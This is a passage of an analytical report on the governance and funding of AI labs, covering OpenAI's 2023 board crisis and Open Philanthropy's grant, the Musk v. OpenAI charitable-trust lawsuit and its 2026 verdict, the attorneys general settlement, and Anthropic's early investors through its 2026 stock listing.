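Dismissing Altman took four of the board's six votes, so Toner and McCauley needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever, a founder and OpenAI's chief scientist. Loeber thinks the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. The 2017 grant had at most helped one or two of the four join the board, so it is misleading to describe the vote as Open Philanthropy using power it had bought.

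Former directors testified in 2026 that they had acted on Altman's "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The dispute was not mainly about whether a particular model was safe. Toner told the court that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reports. She also testified that Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had supplied the documents behind the decision.

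Altman told the same jury that he believed he was trustworthy. But if Toner's account of ChatGPT is right, OpenAI's directors learned of its most important product at the same time as the public, even though they had a legal right to information about the company. That would matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to influence a lab through a board seat.

### Why a legal majority lost

The directors had the legal power to hire and fire the chief executive, and the investors had no vote on it. One observer told Fortune (2023) that it was unusual for people supplying so much capital to have no say in how a company used it. Even so, Altman was back as chief executive within five days of being fired.

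The staff were the most immediate problem. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that more than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and move to Microsoft. Many of them were loyal to Altman. They also held stakes in the for-profit subsidiary, and a plan to let them sell some of those stakes was now in doubt.

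Microsoft made the threat credible. It had invested another $10 billion that year, supplied the computing power OpenAI ran on, and offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Other investors also wanted Altman back. They could not outvote the board, but OpenAI would soon need more of their money.

The directors had authority over the organisation, but not over the researchers, who could leave, or the money and computers, which belonged to others. Had the staff gone to Microsoft, the board would have kept control of a nearly empty lab, while the same people continued the same work at a company with no nonprofit board. DeepMind's founders had used a similar advantage in 2014 to get safety terms from Google, but at OpenAI the staff's ability to leave weakened the board's oversight.

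The board weakened its position by explaining so little. It said that Altman had not been consistently candid but gave no examples, so employees could not weigh its reasons against his account. Sutskever soon turned against the decision and signed the employees' letter, and the board lost its majority.

The board might have avoided this defeat. Prediction markets during the crisis gave Altman a real chance of staying out, and a board that had prepared its case and chosen a successor beforehand might have held on to more of the staff. The directors also won some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and an outside law firm investigated what had happened. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman rejoined it the following March.

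Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superhuman AI, and at least one defender of the grant took this as a sign that the grant had worked. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

### Was it a reasonable grant?

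Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, before the board crisis. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also stressed that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. Board discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot check which decisions he changed. Open Philanthropy had planned a fuller review of whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's work, but it does not seem to have published one.

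Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant, fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more commercial, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine reposted. By then he had also backed Anthropic. The falling-out suggests that OpenAI failed one of Open Philanthropy's own tests, which was whether OpenAI's leaders would stay aligned with the funder on important questions about AI, though it does not prove that the grant was a mistake when he made it.

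Critics on effective altruist forums have gone further, arguing that a group hoping to build AGI was always likely to face enormous financial temptation and that Open Philanthropy should have given less weight to OpenAI's good intentions. Some add that the partnership made OpenAI look safer than it was and drew talented people to work there. Others accept the decision to donate but think the mistake was doing so little to keep the board seat.

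The best defence of Open Philanthropy's grant rests on what people could know in 2017, when OpenAI was a charity without investors or products. Open Philanthropy correctly predicted that OpenAI might become one of the most important organisations in the world, which was far from obvious then, and $30 million was a low price for a vote on its board. Funders who make risky bets will lose many of them, and punishing every loss would teach them to back only safe, minor projects.

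That defence works better for the decision to seek influence than for the terms Open Philanthropy accepted. By OpenAI's account, its leaders realised in early 2017, around the time of the grant, that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they could hope to raise as a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's published reasoning does not discuss what would happen to its influence if OpenAI turned to investors. Open Philanthropy could have asked for a permanent seat or a say in any change of structure. OpenAI might have refused, but it was short of cash that year and had few other donors of this size.

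Some of the relationships outlasted the grant. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. In 2026 he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that still controls the company after a 2025 restructuring. He has a vote on the foundation's board but is a non-voting observer on the company's.

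## Musk v. OpenAI: can a donor enforce the purpose of a gift?

By 2021 Musk had no vote at OpenAI and no further donations to withhold, so a lawsuit was one of the few ways he could still put pressure on it. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case the day before a hearing in June, and filed a new one in federal court in Oakland on 5 August. The case raised an old question in charity law about whether someone who gives money for a purpose can make the recipient stick to it.

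### What turns a gift into a trust

Under California law, a charitable trust requires a donor who intends to create one, identifiable property, and a charitable purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this test in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which sent Musk's case to trial.

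The purpose of the gift is usually the most difficult issue. American judges often look to the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law written by a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under its third edition, a gift to a hospital for its general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift to support medical research does. Gonzalez Rogers noted that research hospitals do medical research anyway, so a specific purpose can overlap with what the charity was already doing.

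A charity must spend even a general gift on the purposes in its founding documents, so naming a specific purpose mainly gives the donor a better chance of being allowed to sue over how the gift is used.

### Who may enforce it

Traditionally, only the state attorney general could sue a charity for misusing its assets. Courts wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by members of the public. But attorneys general cannot watch every charity, and in 1964 California's Supreme Court also allowed suits by trustees and others with a special interest in the trust.

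In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue over the terms of its gift. The donor, a foundation, had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on the condition that the money would move to another medical school if UCLA broke the terms. UCLA took the money but did not appoint anyone qualified. The second edition of the Restatement, from 1959, said that donors as such could not sue, but the 2012 volume of the third edition lists them among those who can.

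In its request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that California had never adopted this change. It said a donor could sue only if he had kept a right to get the gift back, which Musk admitted he had not done. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument, pointing out that the UCLA money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor.

OpenAI's other objection was that Musk had not given it any cash himself. The money had belonged to his donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, and to YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI before it had its own tax exemption. Musk could only advise them where to send it. OpenAI relied on a 2022 case in which a federal appeals court rejected a donor's suit over the fees on his fund at Charles Schwab. The judge thought Musk's case was different because he was suing the charity that ultimately received the money,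 and the intermediaries had followed his advice. She added that OpenAI's rule would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

Her ruling helps donors, many of whom give through such funds. But it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and other courts do not have to follow it.

A California statute also lets a charity's current directors sue over a breach of trust. OpenAI argued that the statute did not cover it because it had incorporated in Delaware, but the judge disagreed. Former directors do not have this right, so Musk lost it when he resigned in February 2018. On the judge's reading, Holden Karnofsky had it until he left the board in 2021. A board seat can give a funder's representative the right to sue as well as a vote, although a director must use that right for the charity's benefit, not the funder's.

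### How the time limit runs

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. The period starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or learns enough that a reasonable person would investigate. Musk filed on 5 August 2024, so his claim was too late if the period started before 5 August 2021.

### The claims and the remedies

Musk and xAI brought 26 claims against OpenAI. The judge dismissed about half of them early on, including one for breach of an express contract, and postponed the antitrust claims and some others to a second phase. The May 2026 verdict dealt with two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman: breach of charitable trust, and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had received a benefit at Musk's expense and it would be unfair to let them keep it.

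He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach, which required him to show that Microsoft actually knew of it and gave substantial help. His best evidence was a March 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, about OpenAI's commercial plans: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Microsoft replied that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had promised in its contracts with Microsoft that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else. The judge thought a jury should decide. Scott's email shows that an outsider immediately suspected donors might object, but not that he knew OpenAI owed them a legal duty.

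*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman off the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times the amount he gave.

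### What OpenAI promised

At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that Musk and Altman had been very close and that their relationship was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reports. The next month the judge refused to freeze OpenAI's restructuring during the case, calling the existence of a trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she also wrote that if a trust existed, the balance would "certainly tip" towards Musk, according to Fortune.

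Musk said he gave money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and open source its technology, meaning publish it for anyone to use. He could point to its founding certificate, but it said only that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". A donor who relies on a charity's founding documents also takes the risk that its board will rewrite them. OpenAI amended its certificate in 2020, and the new version promises only to seek to "distribute" the technology.

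OpenAI answered that Musk's conditions were simply its own public commitments, which applied to every donor. It had reported in its tax filings and audited accounts that it held no restricted donations of this kind. Musk had access to these documents and raised no objection.

The 2017 emails helped Musk's case more. That September, during the argument over control, he wrote to the other founders: "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar message through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk.

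In his private notes, however, Brockman wrote in November that he and Sutskever wanted a "b-corp", a type of for-profit company with a social purpose. He did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

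The notes are strong evidence that Brockman was less committed than he had told Musk, but weaker evidence of a trust. Musk had already given most of his money by then, so the reassurances can at most explain his later payments, just under $10 million towards OpenAI's rent. Brockman also seems to have been uneasy about leaving Musk out of the new company, which is a different wrong from breaking a promise to the public.

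### What Musk proposed himself

OpenAI's lawyers had good evidence against the idea that Musk had insisted on a pure nonprofit. He had sought control of a possible for-profit company, and later, in early 2018, he suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), he also testified that he had supported creating a for-profit entity but objected to the way it came to overshadow the nonprofit and enrich Altman and Brockman.

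That position is coherent, because a charity can own a business that funds its work. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. But the position sets a much vaguer condition than "remain a nonprofit". If some for-profit activity was acceptable, Musk needed to show how much the founders had agreed to. Without a document, he could only offer his own recollection. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no contract or other decisive document had appeared.

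### Where the money went

Nobody seems to have shown that OpenAI spent Musk's cash on the wrong things. About $12.7 million of it paid for OpenAI's offices between 2016 and 2020, and the rest came in quarterly payments while OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit research lab. Musk also donated four Teslas, which went as bonuses to the employees he had picked.

Musk's complaint was mainly about what his money had helped to build. After creating its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. The subsidiary's profits would go first to investors, and the nonprofit would receive only what remained after they had reached their caps, which OpenAI set at more than $250 billion in total.

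Later deals increased the profits Microsoft could take. Its $1 billion investment in 2019 entitled it to up to $20 billion of profits. The cap on its $10 billion investment in 2023 started at $60 billion and was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, so it would have doubled in about four years. Charity law allows a nonprofit to trade assets for fair value. If the jury had reached the merits, it would have had to consider whether OpenAI's nonprofit got a fair deal.

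### What Musk knew, and when

The time limit was OpenAI's strongest defence, because Musk had received so many warnings before August 2021.

| Date | Event | Musk's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | The founders argue over a for-profit company | Suspects he is being "swindled", then accepts their reassurances |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary | Does not reply |
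| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary | Asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | None on record |
| September 2020 | Microsoft gets an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model | Writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for the charitable trust claim** | |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion | Later says he discovered the full extent of the wrong that year |

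Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden the important parts. Altman told him in March 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", which was misleading because the company's profit cap was above $250 billion. There is no evidence that Altman told him the size of the cap or told him that the staff and intellectual property had moved. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk said the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when the 2023 investment removed the profit caps.

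This was a reasonable argument, and before the trial the judge twice refused to dismiss the case over timing. But the legal test is only whether he knew enough to investigate. His public comment in September 2020 is strong evidence that he did, since someone who writes that a company has captured a charity presumably has a reason to ask what happened to its assets. People close to him were also hearing about OpenAI's plans. Zilis had joined the board in 2020, and he was receiving information through an informal channel, which made it harder to claim that he could not have found out.

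### The verdict

The trial lasted three weeks. The nine jurors began deliberating on Monday 18 May 2026, and in under two hours they unanimously found for OpenAI on the first question of the verdict form. They decided that Musk knew before 5 August 2021 about the conduct he complained of (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The finding defeated both claims against OpenAI and the claim against Microsoft. The judge was still hearing Wazzan's evidence on damages, without the jury, when the clerk announced the verdict was ready.

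The jury was only advisory, so the decision was formally Judge Gonzalez Rogers's. She accepted the jury's finding at once and dismissed the claims as untimely. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

Neither she nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. Both sides have since suggested otherwise. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, called the verdict "substantive" and said jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the verdict form supports neither claim.

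Savitt also said Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor. That may be true, since Musk sued the year after he founded xAI, but the jury did not need to decide why he waited.

### Musk's criticism and the appeal

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf". He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the result created a precedent for looting charities.

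The accusation of bias fits poorly with the judge's record in the case. She had let Musk sue as a donor, allowed his claim to proceed despite the use of intermediaries, and offered him an early trial. The precedent he fears is also limited. A finding about what Musk knew by 2021 does not permit other charities to break their promises, and the judge's January ruling on who may sue favors donors more than OpenAI wanted.

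By early December 2026 there was no public report of an appeal ruling, and the judgment stood. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, so Musk's better chance is probably to argue that the judge used the wrong legal test for when the time limit for suing starts. If he won the appeal, the most likely result would be a new trial, in which he would still have to prove that a trust existed.

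### What the attorneys general obtained

The officials with the clearest power to enforce OpenAI's purpose were the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters and most of its assets. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, much longer than Musk had.

Musk tried to use this power. He asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join his case as a plaintiff and listed Bonta as a defendant when he did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk also applied for permission to sue in the state's name but did not get it. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, negotiated with OpenAI instead.

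The two officials had a lot of leverage. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, leaving the nonprofit with shares and a charitable programme but no control. OpenAI could not safely go ahead if either official was likely to sue. Investors were also waiting for the restructuring, and SoftBank could cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not finish it by the end of 2025.

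In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and said it had decided this after talks with both offices. It completed the restructuring that October, with Jennings issuing a statement that she did not object and Bonta signing a memorandum of understanding. The main conditions were:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
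- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to stopping the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and see the same information.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of significant changes in governance.

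These conditions deal with safety much more directly than the remedies Musk sought. Their main weakness is that most of the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company, and they may be slow to overrule their own company decisions when acting for the charity. The Foundation had a year to appoint at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not also serve on the company's board.

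The Foundation kept a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In May 2026 the Daily Journal still put the stake at about a quarter, which would be about $200 billion at the $800 billion valuation in Musk's case. OpenAI has called the Foundation "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

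In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the investors' profit caps. If the total cap had stayed at $250 billion, that claim would have been worth more than a 26% share once OpenAI's total payouts passed about $340 billion. Later investments raised the caps, so the actual threshold was higher. The Foundation exchanged a claim that would pay only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable for a stake that is already worth a great deal. The stake is safer, but the exchange could prove very expensive if AGI creates as much wealth as OpenAI's founders expected.

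Musk's lawsuit may have helped. In March 2025 the judge warned that OpenAI would be in trouble if a trust existed, and two months later OpenAI changed its plan. Musk's discovery requests also brought out documents the public would not otherwise have seen. But former employees and California nonprofits were also pressing the attorneys general to act, so it is hard to say how much was due to Musk.

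### What a donor could do differently

Musk could have avoided the dispute over his conditions with a short signed agreement in 2015. It could have barred OpenAI from transferring technology built with his money to a for-profit company without his consent, and named another charity to receive the money if OpenAI did so. Giving through a donor-advised fund makes this harder, because the fund's rules may not let the donor attach conditions. The fund would have to impose the restriction itself, or the donor would have to give directly. If Open Philanthropy had wanted to sue, its position would have been even weaker than Musk's, because it had labelled its grant as general support.

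He should also have objected in writing when Altman sent him the draft terms in 2018. If he preferred to negotiate, he could have asked OpenAI to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline to sue while the parties talk. Staying silent hurt his case because the deadline passed while OpenAI took on investors and employees who relied on the new structure. Any judge would have found it much harder to undo that structure in 2026 than in 2019.

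Even a well-written restriction normally covers only the donor's own gift, which is a serious limit for AI labs. By 2019, OpenAI could have used Microsoft's first investment to return all of Musk's $38 million and carried on. A donor who wants to control what the whole organisation becomes needs a term in its founding documents, such as a rule that nobody can change its purpose or sell its main assets without a named outsider's consent. Musk was in a good position to ask for such a term in 2015, when OpenAI had few other donors of his size.

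## Anthropic's first investors

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy, left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to start their own lab. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety.

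### The $124 million round

Anthropic (2021) announced its $124 million Series A on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round, which raised nearly as much as OpenAI had received in donations in its first five years.

The announcement named four other investors. Dustin Moskovitz's interest in AI safety was already well known. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss grantmaker that later became Polaris Ventures, was concerned with the suffering that new technologies might cause. AI Business identified James McClave only as from a firm called Infotech, and he has said little publicly about why he invested. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had just finished chairing a US government commission that urged the country to move faster on AI to stay ahead of China. At least three of the five named investors were therefore safety-motivated, but it would be wrong to call the whole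 round safety-motivated.

Anthropic said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer and understand. Dario Amodei described the goal as building "more capable, general, and reliable" systems and then deploying them. The investors could see from the start that their money would pay for bigger models as well as safety research.

Anthropic did not disclose the valuation, and no reliable figure seems to have come out since. Start-ups often sell about a fifth of the company in a Series A. If Anthropic did the same, its post-money valuation was about $620 million, but that is only a guess. Tallinn has written that the founders could have raised the same amount elsewhere, "perhaps even at a better valuation". If a better valuation was available, they sold a larger share of the company than they had to because they wanted these investors.

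Anthropic also did not say how much each investor put in, or whether their shares had voting rights. Series A investors usually get voting rights. Tallinn later said that the shares Alameda bought in 2022 were non-voting, which suggests that his own had voting rights, but he did not say so directly.

### Why the founders chose these backers

Accounts differ on whether Tallinn or Dario Amodei contacted the other first about investing. Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article based on Forbes reporting, says that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. The accounts may both be right, since the two men had met regularly while Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Tallinn could easily have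 called first and received a formal offer some months later.

Tallinn believes the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to strongly influence the company's initial strategy. A venture fund invests other people's money and usually has to return it within about ten years, so it has good reason to push a young company towards products. Tallinn and Moskovitz were investing their own money, so they could wait longer for a return.

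Amodei's statement at the time fits this explanation. He said he was thrilled to have investors who supported Anthropic's mission, and that he expected the company "to concentrate on research in the immediate term". Anthropic did not release its chatbot, Claude, to the public until 2023. Tallinn told Semafor that the company could have released it much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. A venture fund might well have objected to that delay. But the explanation is Tallinn's reading of the founders' motives, and he has some interest in it, because he bears less responsibility for Anthropic if others would gladly have funded it.

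Critics of the investment think the backers' reputations mattered more than their patience. A researcher worried about AI might have hesitated to join a company building large models, but could take some comfort from knowing that two well-known funders of AI safety work had looked at Anthropic and bought shares. Benjamin Hoffman made a similar argument in 2017 about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

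Tallinn accepts that pointing to "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic make its first hires, but says he is not sure. Anthropic had around 40 employees when it announced its Series B in April 2022, up from about a dozen the year before. The investors' effect on this hiring is hard to test because the founders had an unusually strong research record, including GPT-3 and early papers on AI safety, which alone might have attracted most of these people. Investors' names probably mattered most to candidates who already respected the founders but had doubts about the whole enterprise.

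Some critics go further and argue that people worried about AI should have agreed among themselves not to help another company enter the race. One of them, debating the point with Tallinn, conceded that such an agreement would have alienated Anthropic's founders, and that the safety community would have given up whatever influence it had over them, along with any profits from the shares.

### Tallinn's hesitation

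Tallinn shared some of these doubts when he invested. "On the one hand, it's great to have this safety-focused thing," he told Semafor. "On the other hand, this is proliferation." He meant that another lab, even a more careful one, might intensify competition and speed up AI development.

At around that time, he discussed the investment on a call with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI. Neither side has published what was said. Both men were very pessimistic about efforts to build advanced AI, so they were probably not enthusiastic.

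Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, also had the chance to invest in Anthropic but declined. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought would increase the danger. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. Tallinn says the risk of signalling approval made him hesitate too. He still does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he allows that a difference may yet become apparent.

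Dai's worry about bias is serious, and investors may also find it harder to criticise a company in public once they own part of it. Tallinn has still been outspoken. In 2023 he said he was disappointed that Anthropic had not signed an open letter, organised by an institute he co-founded, calling for a six-month pause in AI research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company's policy was not to sign petitions.

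Tallinn went much further in December 2026, a few weeks after the stock market listing. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the BBC he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control. He wanted companies to stop training new models, though they could keep using existing ones. He called the US government's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models a step in the right direction. He was not protecting Anthropic's share price when he praised that decision, but owning the shares could still have softened his views in other ways.

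### Tallinn's choice of director

Tallinn had sat on DeepMind's board, and as the lead investor in Anthropic's Series A he was well placed to ask for a seat on its board. He instead argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before Soares and by then worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn told Semafor he was looking for "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about".

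Muehlhauser got the board seat, and Tallinn connects the appointment with the Series A, which suggests that he joined in or soon after 2021. By 2023 he was one of four directors, along with Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. He left in May 2024, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent.

Muehlhauser knew the arguments about AI risk as well as almost anyone, so he was a sensible choice for what Tallinn wanted. But his independence was limited, because his employer depended on money from Moskovitz and Tuna, and its longtime leader, Karnofsky, was married to Daniela Amodei. These ties would have made it awkward for him to lead opposition to Anthropic's management, though nothing public suggests that he ever wanted to. Karnofsky had faced a similar difficulty on OpenAI's board.

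Moskovitz was only an observer on the board. Critics have written that Karnofsky advised him to invest. That would fit how Moskovitz and his wife made other decisions about AI, but it would also mean that some of the advice came from the husband of one of the people selling the shares.

### The arrival of much larger investors

Safety-motivated investors dominated Anthropic's funding for only about two years. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again in the $580 million Series B, according to the EA Forum. The announcement did not name Moskovitz this time. Most of the money, $500 million, came from Sam Bankman-Fried's Alameda Research.

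After that, the founders turned to the kinds of investors they had at first avoided. Google had invested $300 million by the spring of 2023. Spark Capital led a $450 million round that May, and Razavi joined the board. In September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Training the largest models had become so expensive that individuals, even billionaires, could no longer pay for much of it.

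The rounds then grew very quickly:

| Date | Main new money | Amount raised | Post-money valuation | Part of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tallinn and others (Series A) | $124 million | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| March 2025 | Lightspeed Venture Partners and others | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | About 5.7% |
| May 2026 | Many investors (Series H) | $65 billion | $965 billion | About 6.7% |
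| November 2026 | Stock market listing and private sale | $119.5 billion | About $1.5 trillion | About 8% |

The last column divides the new money by the valuation. For the listing, it excludes shares sold by the founders. An early investor who bought nothing in the last three of these sales would have seen her percentage stake shrink by about a fifth, in addition to the dilution from every other round.

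Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the listing prospectus, puts the total Anthropic had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion. The Series A was less than a thousandth of that. He adds that Anthropic still had $131 billion of it on hand, so the Series A was a larger, though still very small, share of what the company had spent.

### Who owned Anthropic at the listing

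Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale.

By then Amazon and Google were the largest outside shareholders. The figures for their stakes come from the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The co-founders' figures below are based on share counts in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The values of the venture firms' stakes come from *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026).

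| Holder | Paid in | Part of the company | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | 14.6% | $161 billion |
| Google | About $33 billion | 13.4% | $147 billion |
| The seven co-founders | Founders' shares | About 12.6% | About $139 billion |
| Lightspeed Venture Partners | Not given | Under 5% | About $25 billion |
| Menlo Ventures | Not given | Under 5% | About $25 billion |
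| Bessemer Venture Partners | Not given | Under 5% | About $10 billion |
| Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other Series A investors | Part of $124 million, plus later purchases | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

These percentages count only shares that already existed, which were worth about $1.1 trillion at the listing price. The more common figure of $1.5 trillion also includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees and to lenders whose loans can be converted into shares. Amazon is one of those lenders, and its stake would rise to 23.6% if it could convert all of its loans.

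Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic in June, according to Fortune (2026), and kept its stake close to that by buying about $10 billion of the shares in the private sale. Early individual investors would have had to spend billions of dollars in each sale to do the same.

The Series A investors' stakes may now be very small percentages of Anthropic but still be very valuable, since 0.1% of the company was worth about $1.1 billion at the listing price. The New York Times article that Jacobine reposted says only that Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake would be worth billions, which could mean well under 1% of the company. Forbes.kz credits Anthropic with making Tallinn a billionaire, although Semafor had already called him one in 2023.

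Even without votes, Amazon and Google can put pressure on Anthropic. They supply its chips and computing power, resell its models and compete with it. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. The prospectus warns that these partners might favour their own computing needs, or those of rival labs they have invested in, and might learn things about Anthropic that help them compete. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $231 billion with Amazon and Google over roughly the next decade, more than four times what the two have invested in it.

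## Alameda's $500 million: motives, terms and whose money it was

Alameda Research invested four times as much in Anthropic as the whole Series A had raised. It bought shares about six months after that round, when Anthropic had no product to sell. A New York jury later heard that the money came from FTX's customers.

### Dates and parties

Reports disagree about the year of the purchase. Huxiu's Chinese article *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", 2026) dates it to October 2021. Grigera Naón's *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (2026) repeats the New York Times's date of late 2021. But Anthropic did not announce its $580 million Series B until 29 April 2022, the day SiliconANGLE published *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022).

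The most likely explanation for the conflicting dates is that Alameda bought its shares in 2021, before the other investors, and that 2022 is when the round was announced. A private company can sell shares to its main investor, let smaller investors join over the next few months, and announce the round once it is complete. Huxiu writes that Anthropic had about 40 employees when Alameda invested, but that figure also appears in the April 2022 announcement, so the lab was probably smaller in October 2021.

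The announcement named Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX, as the leader of the round and did not mention Alameda. The buyer was Alameda Research Ventures, which appears in the bankruptcy case under its later name, Clifton Bay Investments. Bankman-Fried owned about 90% of Alameda, and his FTX co-founder, Gary Wang, owned the rest. FTX was a separate company with outside shareholders such as the venture firm Sequoia Capital. Customers had deposited money on its exchange to trade with, and Alameda was supposed to be just another customer.

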